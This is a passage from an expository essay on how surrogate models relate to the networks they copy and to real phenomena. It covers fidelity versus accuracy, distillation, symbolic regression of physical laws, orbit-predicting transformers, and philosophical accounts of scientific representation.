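The theorem requires that g be the best approximation to h in its class, and that the class be convex and contain f. A class is convex if every weighted average of two functions in the class is also in the class. Linear functions have this property, but one-question trees do not, because the average of a tree that splits on rainfall and one that splits on nitrogen needs both questions.

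The proof starts with a small step from g towards f. The step stays in the class because the class is convex, and it cannot end closer to h because g is already the closest function in the class. The angle at g between the directions to h and to f must therefore be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from h to f is then at least the sum of the squared distances from h to g and from g to f.

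Suppose yield rises in a straight line with rainfall, but the network has learned a curve with false bends. The network's squared distance from f is 0.5, and the best straight-line surrogate's squared distance from the network is 0.3. Because the inequality is an equality for linear functions, the surrogate's squared distance from f is 0.2. If the bends were real and the network had got them exactly right, the same 0.3 would all be the surrogate's error. Someone who sees only the fidelity score cannot tell these two cases apart.

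Charikar and colleagues also prove a weaker version for phenomena that the surrogate's class can only approximate and for surrogates fitted to a finite sample. This version adds error terms that shrink as the approximation improves and the sample grows. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain in accuracy closely matched the disagreement. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to the error measures commonly used to train classifiers.

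These results contradict an axiom proposed in *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025), that a surrogate is always less true to the real system than the model that generated its training data. (The paper uses "fidelity" for closeness to the real system.) The paper gives two reasons: a surrogate learns from a finite number of points, so it has to guess between them, and it discards the physical relationships built into the original. Both are good reasons to expect a loss when the original is a sound physical simulation. But the axiom is false as a general rule about predictions, because a surrogate too simple to copy a network's errors can be more accurate than the network.

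### Correlations

Scientists often report how well two sets of numbers correlate. If the surrogate's outputs have a correlation of 0.8 with the model's, and the model's have a correlation of 0.8 with f, it is tempting to conclude that the surrogate must also track f fairly well. The guarantee is much weaker:

$$\rho(g,f) \ge \rho(g,h)\,\rho(h,f) - \sqrt{(1-\rho(g,h)^2)(1-\rho(h,f)^2)}$$

If the surrogate g has a correlation of 0.8 with the model, and the model has a correlation of 0.8 with the phenomenon f, the correlation between g and f can be as low as 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and 0.8 corresponds to about 37 degrees. The angle between g and f can therefore be anywhere from 0 to about 74 degrees, which means their correlation can be anywhere from 1 down to 0.28. To guarantee a correlation of 0.8 between g and f, the other two correlations would both have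 to be about 0.95. If the squares of those two correlations add up to less than 1, as with 0.7 and 0.7, the correlation between g and f could be positive or negative.

### Eshbaugh's experiments

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured both fidelity and accuracy on real data. For each data set, Eshbaugh trained a neural network, fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions, and fitted a baseline linear model directly to the outcomes. On medical insurance costs, the surrogate's fidelity to the network, measured by R-squared, was 0.92. Against the actual costs, R-squared was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for the baseline and 0.67 for the surrogate.

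The drop from 0.87 to 0.78 occurs because the relationship between the inputs and the costs is not perfectly linear, and no linear model can capture the nonlinear part. The further drop to 0.67 is harder to explain, because the baseline is also a linear model and does better.

If the variance of the costs is scaled to 1, the network leaves 0.13 unexplained, the baseline 0.22 and the surrogate 0.33. If both linear models are least-squares fits and all the figures describe the same distribution of cases, the baseline is the best linear approximation to the costs, and the surrogate is the best linear approximation to the network's predictions. The difference between them is therefore the best linear approximation to the network's error. Because the baseline is a least-squares fit, any other linear model's mean squared error exceeds the baseline's by the mean squared difference between the two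 models, which for the surrogate is 0.33 − 0.22 = 0.11.

A simple linear correction would remove 0.11 of the network's error of 0.13 and raise its R-squared to 0.98. Networks trained on squared error seldom leave so much error that is so easy to remove. The network's predictions would also have to vary more than the costs, whereas good predictions normally vary less than the outcomes. The baseline misses a nonlinear part of the costs with a variance of 0.22, and the network's error in that part would be only 0.02, so the nonlinear part of its predictions would need a variance of at least (√0.22 − √0.02)², or about 0.107. A fidelity of 0.92 means that this part makes up only 8% of the variance of the predictions, so their total variance would have to be at least 1.3.

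Overfitting does not explain the gap either. If the network had nearly memorised its training records, its predictions for them would be close to the real costs, and the two linear fits would be almost the same. A likelier cause is that the linear models were not fitted or scored on the same records, or that one of the fits was not a true least-squares solution. Fitting both linear models exactly on the same records and scoring all the models on one test set would settle the question. Until then, the 0.67 is weak evidence that copying a network makes a linear model worse.

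In Eshbaugh's experiment on Californian house prices, the network learned only from the middle 80% of the income distribution. Eshbaugh tested the network and its linear surrogate on that range and on both ends of the distribution, measuring root mean squared error against actual prices. The experiment does not depend on a comparison with a baseline.

| Income group | Fidelity (R-squared) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
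|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate's fidelity was nearly the same in the middle of the income range and at the top, but it predicted much worse than the network in the middle and somewhat better at the top. The high-income homes were outside the network's training range, and the network's error there was nearly twice as large, so a straight line could easily do better by accident. The surrogate's own error was also largest for these homes.

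### Knowledge distillation

The largest body of evidence on copying models comes from knowledge distillation, in which engineers train a student network on the outputs of a teacher, typically a larger network or a group of networks. They usually do this to get most of the teacher's accuracy from a model that takes less computation to run. The student isn't interpretable, but engineers fit it the same way as a surrogate.

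Stanton and colleagues tested whether student networks that predict accurately also match their teachers closely. They trained networks to sort small photographs into 100 classes, and gave the students extra synthetic images labelled by the teacher. When student and teacher had the same design, the student was initially more accurate than the teacher. Adding more images made it agree with the teacher more often, but its accuracy fell and it lost that advantage. When the teacher was a group of three networks, fidelity and accuracy rose together. The squared-error equation would lead one to expect this, although the measure is different. Averaging several networks cancels some of their individual errors, so a student has less to gain by departing from the average.

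The students were not very good copies in either case. The best agreement with a group of five networks was 86% on test images, and students that had learned from a different teacher agreed with the group nearly as often. A student's capacity was not the main obstacle, since even students of the same design as their teacher failed to match it. On one smaller network, training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement on the training images only from 79% to 83%. But when Stanton and colleagues started the student with weights more than about a third of the way from random values to the teacher's, agreement reached nearly 100%. An exact copy existed, but training could not find it from a random start. A surrogate may therefore have poor fidelity because it was poorly fitted, rather than because it is too simple for its model.

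Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, repeated the comparison using language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation raised the smallest models' average scores by up to about 10%. A student's performance had no significant correlation with how often it gave the same answer as its teacher on four of six sets of mathematics problems and all eight sets of common-sense questions. On the other two mathematics sets, the correlation was negative, at −0.63 and −0.37. It is not entirely clear what "performance" means here. The paper also reports a strong negative correlation between "student performance" and model size, which makes sense only if performance there means improvement through distillation. The students that agreed least with their teacher may therefore have been those that improved most, not those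 that scored highest. The students' written reasoning was also no closer to the teacher's when they did well.

### A surrogate built to replace its model

Insurers in many countries have to document how they set prices, which is hard with a black box. In *When stakes are high*, Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020) built a surrogate that an insurer could use instead of its black box, a goal Zhou calls extracting rules "using" a model. The black boxes predicted how many claims a motorist would make, and each was a sum of between 474 and 3,216 small decision trees.

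The method takes from the black box only how it treats each feature. For every value of a feature such as the driver's age, it computes the black box's average prediction when everyone in the data is given that value. It groups values with similar averages, so ages that the black box treats alike fall in one band, and does the same for important pairs of features. It then fits a formula with one adjustment per group to the actual claims. The number of groups also depends on how well the formula predicts actual claims.

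The result is a table of percentages that a person can check. In one portfolio, the formula raised the predicted claim rate by 72% for women. EU rules have barred insurers from pricing by gender since 2012, and an insurer using a formula like this can see the adjustment and remove it.

Over six portfolios, the formula's prediction error was on average 0.64% higher than the black box's. A linear model and a shallow tree that Henckaerts and colleagues fitted to the black box's predictions had errors 4.79% and 1.97% higher than the black box's. The formula also matched those predictions most closely, although it had never been fitted to them. Its average R-squared against them was 0.90, compared with 0.75 for the linear model and 0.78 for the tree. But the formula could use many more groups than the tree had branches, and it could include combinations of features that the linear model could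 not, so the comparison does not show that fitting to outcomes is a better way to get fidelity.

On four of the six portfolios, the three surrogates ranked in the same order for fidelity to the black box and accuracy in predicting claims. On another, the linear model matched the black box most closely, but the formula predicted claims more accurately. On the remaining one, the linear model matched the black box more closely than the tree did but predicted claims less accurately.

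### Compromises between fidelity and accuracy

Zhou's claim that compromise is pointless is too strong if it concerns how to build a surrogate. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues' standard method of distillation, which Stanton and colleagues describe, trains the student on a weighted mixture of two errors, one against the true labels and one against the teacher's outputs. With squared error, it is easy to see what such a mixture does. For a weight α between 0 and 1,

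$$\alpha(g-y)^2 + (1-\alpha)(g-h)^2 = \big(g - [\alpha y + (1-\alpha)h]\big)^2 + \alpha(1-\alpha)(y-h)^2$$

The last part does not depend on g, so the mixture amounts to fitting the surrogate to a blend of the outcome and the model's prediction. This can be sensible even for someone who cares only about accuracy. A single harvest y contains a good deal of luck, while a good network's prediction h(x) contains much less but may be systematically wrong, so the blend trades luck against systematic error. This trade may explain why TREPAN's trees, which learned from a network's labels, predicted better than trees fitted to the recorded outcomes, although TREPAN also had many more examples to learn from.

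Zhou has the better case, however, on how to judge the finished surrogate. A surrogate with 95% fidelity and 80% accuracy has the same average score as one with 80% fidelity and 95% accuracy, but an auditor would want the more faithful one and an insurer the more accurate one.

A scientist who wants to learn about wheat from her tree fits neither description. She doesn't want to replace the network, and she is interested in the network only because it predicts yields. If she has harvest records, she can measure the tree's accuracy directly. Often she has few, while the network can label as many fields as she likes. Fidelity then gives her a limit on the tree's error:

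$$\big|\text{RMSE}(g,h) - \text{RMSE}(h,y)\big| \le \text{RMSE}(g,y) \le \text{RMSE}(g,h) + \text{RMSE}(h,y)$$

where RMSE is the square root of the mean squared error. In the example with four fields, the network's RMSE was 0.71 and the tree's disagreement with it was 1, so the tree's RMSE had to be between 0.29 and 1.71 tonnes. It was 0.71 in harvest A and 1.58 in harvest B. The range is wide because the tree is a crude copy, and a closer copy would narrow it. The limit holds only if the network is as accurate on the new fields as it was on the ones where she tested it, and the high-income homes in California are a warning about that.

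She needs the two scores separately for this purpose. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) report them that way in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, for explanations that are not themselves surrogates. SHAP, for instance, gives a number to each feature of each case. To turn these numbers into a predictor, they plot the numbers for rainfall against rainfall across many fields, smooth the points into a curve, do the same for every other feature, and add up the curves. They fit only the overall level to the predictions or the outcomes, so a good score has to come from the explanation. They then compute R-squared on unseen cases twice, once against the model's output and once against the real outcome.

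Across 13 real and 9 synthetic data sets, the best method depended on whether the features were independent. When they were, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence curves, which plot average predictions of the kind Henckaerts and colleagues used. On real data, where features usually depend on one another, SHAP did best.

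## Turning a learned function into a formula or theory

The philosopher Florian Boge (2025), in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, separates the proximate aim of an explanation, which is to make some aspect of a model understandable, from the ultimate aim, which depends on where people use the model. In a hospital, the ultimate aim may be to get patients to accept the most reliable treatment. In hiring, it may be to make someone answerable for a decision. If an employee can see that a program ranked an applicant last because of her race, the employee is responsible for acting on the ranking. In science, Boge argues, the ultimate aim is to understand the phenomenon, even when the explanation only helps to check that a model is reliable.

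Boge sketches three paths from a model to that understanding. An explanation may reveal how the model gets its predictions, and scientists may then study the phenomenon in the same way, for example by looking at a feature nobody had thought relevant. They may instead use what they learn about the model to build a different, explanatory model that matches the original's predictions. They may also skip the explanation and study the predictions directly, though Boge expects this to give a weaker kind of understanding.

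A scientist who builds a readable model to match the predictor's success is doing what Zhou calls extracting rules "using" a network. The readable model could be a tree, but physicists usually want an equation.

### Symbolic regression

To find a formula by symbolic regression, the agronomist could give a search program each field's rainfall and nitrogen along with her network's prediction. The program starts with random formulas and scores each one for error and complexity, where complexity is roughly the number of symbols. It keeps the better formulas, changes them at random (for example, by swapping a plus for a times or replacing part of a formula with a constant) and scores them again. After many rounds, it returns the best formula it has found at each level of complexity.

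Someone then has to choose between a simple formula and a slightly more accurate one. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, chose the formula with the largest value of

$$-\frac{\Delta \log(\text{error})}{\Delta(\text{complexity})}$$

where both differences are from the next simpler formula on the list. These are some of the formulas from one of their searches. The search was fitting part of a network trained on simulated particles, which attract one another with a force proportional to 1/r. Here r is the distance between two particles, Δx and Δy are its horizontal and vertical parts, and m₂ is the mass of the attracting particle.

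| Complexity | Formula | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −34.8Δx/r² | 31.17 |
| 10 | −15.6m₂Δx/r² | 7.93 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 2.48 |
| 16 | (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 0.47 |
| 18 | (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 0.42 |

Increasing the complexity from 14 to 16 removes about four-fifths of the error, while increasing it again to 18 removes only a tenth of what is left. The rule therefore picks the formula with complexity 16, which has the right form because a displacement divided by r² shrinks as 1/r.

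The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables, so searching for a formula often fails on raw data. When Cranmer and colleagues ran such a search directly on the positions of six interacting particles, it returned a meaningless equation that fitted poorly.

### Force laws from a graph network

Cranmer and colleagues got around this by training a graph network, whose structure divides the problem into small parts. A message function takes the properties of two particles and produces a list of numbers, called a message. The network adds up the messages sent to each particle, and a second function uses the sum and the particle's own properties to predict, in this case, the particle's acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, since each neighbour exerts a force on a particle, and the sum of the forces divided by the particle's mass is its acceleration.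 But the network trains only on accelerations, so the training data don't specify what the messages should be.

The search can then treat the two functions separately. If each has a billion candidate formulas, this means checking two billion formulas, whereas searching for both at once would mean checking a billion billion pairs.

The simulations contained four or eight particles in two or three dimensions, under six kinds of force. Cranmer and colleagues trained four versions of the network for each simulation. The standard version had messages of 100 numbers. Another had messages with one number per spatial dimension. The other two had long messages but a training penalty that favoured messages carrying little information.

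Short messages help because forces add. Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles. Leaving mass aside, the second function φ must turn one message into one force, and the sum of two messages into the sum of two forces:

$$\varphi(e_1 + e_2) = F_1 + F_2 = \varphi(e_1) + \varphi(e_2)$$

A smooth function with this property is linear. If messages and forces also have the same number of components, φ is normally invertible, so each message is a rotated or stretched copy of the true force. A message of 100 numbers could encode the force in many other ways.

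The first two columns of figures below are for springs in two dimensions. The last column shows how many times the search recovered the correct law in eight attempts (four of the forces, each in two and three dimensions).

| Version | Prediction error | R-squared between messages and true forces | Laws recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.047 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Two or three numbers | 0.046 | 1.00 | 8 |
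| Penalty on size (L1) | 0.045 | 1.00 | 6 |
| Penalty on information (KL) | 1.7 | 0.88 | 4 |

The first three versions predicted almost equally well, but one never yielded the correct law and another always did, so nobody could have told from their accuracy which would yield it. The version that did best relied on knowing how many components a force has, which scientists may not know for a new phenomenon. Cranmer and colleagues make no general claim about when the method will succeed.

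*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mechanistic interpretation, which describes the operations inside a model, from functional interpretation, which describes only how its outputs depend on its inputs. The force laws are mechanistic interpretations because each formula describes an internal part of the network, while the agronomist's tree is a functional one.

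### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also tried the method where nobody knew the right formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict a halo's overdensity δ, the amount by which the density there exceeds the average, as a fraction of the average. Their data were 215,854 halos from one simulation of the universe. A graph network with a penalty on message size learned to predict δ from the masses, positions and velocities of each halo and its neighbours. Only one of the 100 numbers in its messages carried any information. Symbolic regression on the two parts of the network gave

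$$\hat\delta_i = a + \frac{s_i}{b + c\,M_i}, \qquad s_i = \sum_{\text{neighbours } j} \frac{M_j + k}{(q\,d_{ij})^{n} + p}$$

where M is mass, d is the distance between two halos, s is the sum over a halo's neighbours, and the other seven letters (a, b, c, k, n, p and q) are constants. The formula's mean absolute error was 0.088, against 0.121 for a formula that the researchers had designed by hand and 0.421 for always predicting the same value.

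They then removed the densest fifth of the halos, those with δ above 1, and trained a new network on the rest. The search gave a formula of the same form. On the halos inside and outside the training range, the mean absolute errors were:

| | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network's error more than doubled outside the training range, while the formula's rose by a tenth. But the formula is not purely a surrogate for the network, because Cranmer and colleagues took only its form from the network and fitted its constants to the simulation data to avoid accumulating approximation errors.

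A formula might generalise better than the network it came from for several reasons. Networks of this type are made of many linear pieces, and beyond the training data they extend the last piece in a straight line. The formula has only seven constants, fitted to the whole training set, so it has little flexibility to fit chance features of the data at the edge of the range. It may also be too simple to reproduce some of the network's errors. Charikar and colleagues' theorem describes this effect, but it does not strictly apply, because the average of two short formulas is usually a longer formula. Finally, the phenomenon itself may be simple. Cranmer and colleagues quote the physicist Eugene Wigner, who thought it a kind of miracle that mathematics suits the laws of physics so well.

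None of these reasons guarantees anything. A parabola might describe how yield depends on rainfall in ordinary years but predict a negative yield in a very wet one. The dark-matter result is also a single case. Within the training range, the network was more accurate than the formula, so it had learned something real that the formula lacks.

It is less clear what the formula reveals about dark matter. The fitted value of the exponent n is about 20, so the sum behaves almost like the total mass within a fixed radius. A neighbour 10% inside that radius gets about 90% of the full weight, and one 10% outside gets about 13%. The overdensity that the network learned to predict was a smoothed density, which also depends on the matter within some distance of the halo, so part of the formula may describe how the researchers smoothed the data.

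In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) call a model interpretable if people can follow its structure, and explainable if they can also connect that structure to what they know about the subject. The dark-matter formula is interpretable in this sense, since anyone can compute with it, but it is only partly explainable. Cranmer and colleagues could explain why near and heavy neighbours should count for more, but they left its other differences from the hand-designed formula for later work.

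### Wrong laws from a good predictor

Even a perfect predictor may not determine a law. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) gives an example. Gravity pulls a planet towards its star with a force proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance between them, while a spring would pull it with a force proportional to r. On a circular orbit r never changes, so a spring of the right stiffness would exert the same force as gravity at every point. Both laws would fit every observation of that orbit, and no method could choose between them without data from other distances.

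Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a case where the data did contain enough information. They simulated ten million solar systems with orbits of many shapes and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its R-squared on new systems was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of that from assuming the planet had not moved since the previous step.

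The transformer predicts positions, not forces. To get forces from it, Vafa and colleagues trained it further, which is called fine-tuning, on the true strength of the force in 9,000 systems with one planet and one star. They added two observations from each of 1,000 test systems and had the transformer predict the force at other points in those systems. Then they ran symbolic regression on 1,000 of these predictions, using the two masses and the distance as inputs, and repeated this five times with different random points. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The five searches returned five different formulas, including

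$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \quad \text{and} \quad F \propto \sin\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

As a control, they replaced the transformer with a very simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted the force from the two most similar cases in the training data. The search recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions all five times, so the data and the search were good enough, and the problem was the transformer's predictions. Training a transformer only on systems of two bodies with similar masses did not help, and the search then produced the formula F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

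The changing formulas are good evidence that the force predictions followed no simple law, but they don't show that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, as Vafa and colleagues conclude. The five samples were random points from one test set, and the predictions all came from one fine-tuned network, so there was only one function to describe. When no short formula fits a function well, a search will return whatever happens to suit the sample. The first formula above is practically a constant, because a planet in these simulations has at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so cos(cos(2.19m₁)) is always about 0.5403. A fidelity score for each formula would help to settle the matter.

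Such a network might learn only what it needs to predict the next step, rather than the underlying rules. In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the moves of the board game Othello and then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it often allowed the same legal next moves as the true board. A network that only has to predict legal moves can treat two different boards alike if they allow the same moves.

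### Replies to the orbit experiment

Two papers from early 2026 dispute what the failure means. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the fine-tuning. They kept the weights of an orbit-predicting transformer fixed and fitted a linear probe (a weighted sum of the network's internal values) to the true force. On new kinds of solar system, the probe's output correlated with the force at 0.91. After the whole network was fine-tuned, the correlation was 0.05. On this account, the orbit predictor contained information about force, but the fine-tuning used in the test destroyed it.

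The objection is partly sound, because Vafa and colleagues' formulas describe the fine-tuned network, which is a different function from the one that predicted the orbits. But Internò and colleagues trace the damage to fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. That matches a smaller experiment, in which Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on our solar system, whereas the five formulas came from systems whose stars had between half and five times the Sun's mass.

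Internò and colleagues also ran symbolic regression on their probe's output and report that it recovered the inverse-square law. Their formula adds a second term, which they call residual noise, to 1/r². The star's mass appears only in this second term, whereas in Newton's law it multiplies 1/r². The probe's predictions were also off by 24.5% on average.

A probe can also recover a formula that was used to compute its training labels. In one fluid experiment, Internò and colleagues recovered E ≈ 1.48P for the energy of a turbulent gas, close to the correct 1.5P, but they had trained the probe on energies computed as 1.5P. The result shows that the pressure P is easy to read from the network's internal values, while the factor of 1.5 came from the labels. Cranmer and colleagues' force laws are stronger evidence in this respect because their networks were never given forces as labels.

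Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the transformer failed to learn Newtonian mechanics and ask why. They trace the failure partly to the encoding of positions by Vafa and colleagues, who cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own set of numbers. These numbers were random at first, so the network had to learn from training which bins were close together. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from them with an R-squared of only 0.86. A network that represents positions poorly cannot compute distances well, and the force depends on distance.

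Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to make long predictions stable. They then varied how many past positions the network received. The figures are R-squared values for linear probes.

| Past positions | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

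$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}\,\Delta t^2$$

where **a** is the acceleration. A network that receives only two positions has to work out the acceleration, and so in effect the force. With 100 positions it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler did before Newton. The networks with more past positions predicted better, so here the better predictor was the less Newtonian one. An ellipse is not a mistake, of course. It describes correctly where the planet goes, and a formula for it would be an accurate surrogate that says nothing about why the planet goes there.

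The remedy of using two positions fails when stars differ in mass, which limits its use for real discovery. Two positions give a planet's location and velocity but not the mass of its star, so a network restricted to them could not predict the next position. Every star had the same mass in Liu and colleagues' simulations, but the masses varied in Vafa and colleagues' data. Liu and colleagues also point out that a probe can only test for a quantity that somebody has already thought of.

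The successful cases seem to depend on knowledge built into the network. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 graph network by Lemos and colleagues that did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, but its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. Cranmer and colleagues built in less, only that influences between pairs of particles add up and that messages should be small. In each of these cases, a correct formula came from a network whose structure already resembled the phenomenon's. Scientists who do not know the phenomenon's structure cannot check for that resemblance.

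### Matching a network's ordering with known variables

Scientists can also search among quantities they already understand instead of searching for a new formula. Boge cites a method from particle physics, described in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space* (Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson, 2021). High-energy particle collisions often produce narrow sprays of particles called jets, and the task is to distinguish jets produced by a W boson from ordinary jets. A neural network given images of the jets did this better than a combination of six standard variables designed by physicists, and the researchers wanted to know what the six variables lacked.

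They compared the network with candidate variables by the order in which each ranks jets. To classify jets, a physicist sets a threshold on the network's output and accepts everything above it. Only the order of the outputs matters for this, since doubling or squaring every (positive) output changes nothing if the threshold changes too. The measure of agreement between a variable g and the network h is therefore

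$$P\big[(g(x)-g(x'))\,(h(x)-h(x')) > 0\big]$$

where x is a random jet from a W boson and x′ a random ordinary jet. It is 1 if g and h always put the two jets in the same order, and 0.5 if their orderings are unrelated.

The method starts with the known variables and collects the pairs of jets that these variables order differently from the network. It then searches a large library of other physical variables, built from the particles' energies and the angles between them, and adds the one that agrees best with the network on those pairs. It repeats this until the set of variables orders jets much as the network does. The selected variables closed the gap in performance and included a type that jet researchers had overlooked.

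This is a search for fidelity to the network, but its result is also about physics because each variable already has a physical meaning. The method assumes that where the network and the standard variables disagree, the network is usually closer to the truth. It also assumes that the library contains what the network uses, or something that orders jets the same way. Boge adds that researchers have developed such methods on well-understood benchmark data, and that applying them to new, poorly understood data might be much harder.

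### Using a model in place of noisy data

A scientist who already has a theory can use a predictor to find the theory's mistakes. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) recommend examining the cases where the theory's predictions differ most from those of a well-trained model. Scientists usually examine the cases where the theory's predictions differ most from the observations, but when the data are noisy, many of those differences are due to chance. The method's name refers to errors that a theorist should regret because the outcome was predictable.

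Suppose a psychologist's theory predicts that 60% of people will choose to save the larger group in some moral dilemma, when the true figure is 70%. If ten people answered, chance would typically move the observed share about 14 percentage points from 70%, which is more than the theory's 10-point error. A network trained on millions of answers to other dilemmas might come within 3 points of the true figure. Its prediction would then differ from the theory's by 7 to 13 points, which would reveal the theory's mistake. If a thousand people had answered, chance would typically move the observed share by only about 1.5 points, and the psychologist would do better to compare the theory with the data than with the network.

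Agrawal and colleagues applied the method to the Moral Machine, a public collection of about 40 million decisions about which of two groups a self-driving car should spare. They looked for what the largest differences between the theory's and the network's predictions had in common, added it to the theory and compared again. The theory improved when they added principles about how the two groups differ, for example in age or sex. They also tested some of the effects in new experiments.

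The method in effect judges a theory g against h instead of y. This is harmless if h is the optimal predictor, since the cross term in the squared-error equation then vanishes. If h has a systematic error, the theorist may end up explaining the network's mistakes. The method works only if the network is closer to the truth than the data are in the cases where the network and the theory disagree, and good average accuracy does not ensure that. It does not matter how the network arrives at its predictions.

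A predictor can also show how much a theory leaves unexplained. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, define a theory's completeness as the share of the achievable reduction in error that it attains. (The property of feature attributions with the same name is unrelated.)

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

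The naive error is the error of a simple rule, such as always predicting the average, and the best error is the lowest that any function of the same inputs could have. If always predicting the average yield has a mean squared error of 4, the agronomist's theory has an error of 2.2, and the lowest possible error is 1, then the theory's completeness is (4 − 2.2)/(4 − 1), or 60%. Its R-squared is only 45%, which makes the theory look worse than it is, because no theory with these inputs could get above 75%.

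When the same inputs recur many times, scientists can estimate the lowest possible error from the average outcome at each input. Otherwise they can use the error of a good machine-learning model. If the agronomist's network has an error of 1.3, the theory's estimated completeness is 1.8/2.7, or 67%. A mediocre network makes this estimate too high, and a network worse than the theory would push it above 100%.

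Completeness requires less of the model than scientific regret minimization does, because the calculation uses only the model's overall error. It also depends on which inputs the scientists measured. A theory of yield that uses rainfall alone may be 95% complete relative to rainfall, but much less complete once soil nitrogen is added to the inputs. Low completeness means that a better theory of the same inputs is possible, while high completeness means that further gains in prediction will have to come from measuring something else. High completeness does not show that the theory has the right mechanism, since the spring law would be 100% complete on circular orbits.

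## What makes one thing a scientific representation of another

For the driest of the four test fields, the agronomist's tree gives 3 tonnes per hectare and her network predicts 2. In harvest A the field yields 3. The tree is therefore wrong about this field as a description of the network, but right as a description of wheat. We have to settle what a surrogate is about, which philosophers call its target, before we can call it mistaken.

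Philosophers of science disagree about what makes a model represent a particular target and how studying the model can teach us about that target. They developed their accounts for models of ships, atoms and cities, but we can also apply them to a model of another model.

### Surrogative reasoning

Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, give the example of a shipbuilder who must choose a new engine for an old ocean liner. The engine has to overcome the water's resistance at the required speed, and a wrong guess would be expensive. So she builds a small model of the ship, tows it through a tank, measures the resistance and converts the result into a claim about the liner.

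In 1991 the philosopher Chris Swoyer used the term "surrogative reasoning" for drawing conclusions about a target by reasoning about something that stands in for it. Such reasoning takes more than a label. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen argue that people at dinner can make a salt shaker represent Madagascar just by agreeing that it does. The salt shaker then denotes Madagascar, meaning it stands for the island as a name would. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) objects that the agreement gives nobody a way to learn about Madagascar from the salt shaker.

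A model can also represent its target inaccurately. Suppose the shipbuilder has no plans of the liner and tows an empty barrel instead of a model ship. The barrel is a bad model of the liner, but it is still a model of it. If only accurate models counted as representations, an inaccurate model would have no target to be wrong about. An account of representation must therefore allow for misrepresentation. It must also explain why the model ship represents the liner and not the other way round.

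### Similarity

The simplest proposal, that a model M represents a target T if and only if the two are similar, fails because similarity is not sufficient for representation. Nelson Goodman pointed out that similarity, unlike representation, always runs in both directions, and that everything is similar to itself, while most things do not represent themselves. Any two things are also similar in some respect, and counting only the relevant respects does not solve the problem. In Hilary Putnam's example, an ant crawling over sand leaves a track that happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, and its track is not a picture of him.

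Ronald Giere therefore included the model's user in his account of representation. He held that M represents T if and only if someone uses M to represent T by proposing, for some purpose, that the two are similar in certain respects and to certain degrees. The shipbuilder might propose that her model matches the liner's proportions to within 1%, in order to estimate resistance. If the liner turns out to be proportionally wider than this margin allows, the model misrepresents it, but the model is still about the liner because she proposed that the two were similar.

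Michael Weisberg measures similarity by comparing features, each with a weight w that depends on the purpose. In a simplified form,

$$\text{similarity}(M,T) = \frac{w(\text{shared})}{w(\text{shared}) + w(\text{only in } M) + w(\text{only in } T)}$$

The shipbuilder would give the shape of the hull a large weight and the colour of the paint none.

In Giere's definition, the user's proposal gives the model its target, and similarity only determines whether the model is accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that similarity no longer helps explain what makes something a representation. But Poznic (2016), in *Representation and Similarity*, argues that the standard objections show that similarity is not sufficient for representation, while leaving open whether some degree of it is necessary.

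### Shared structure

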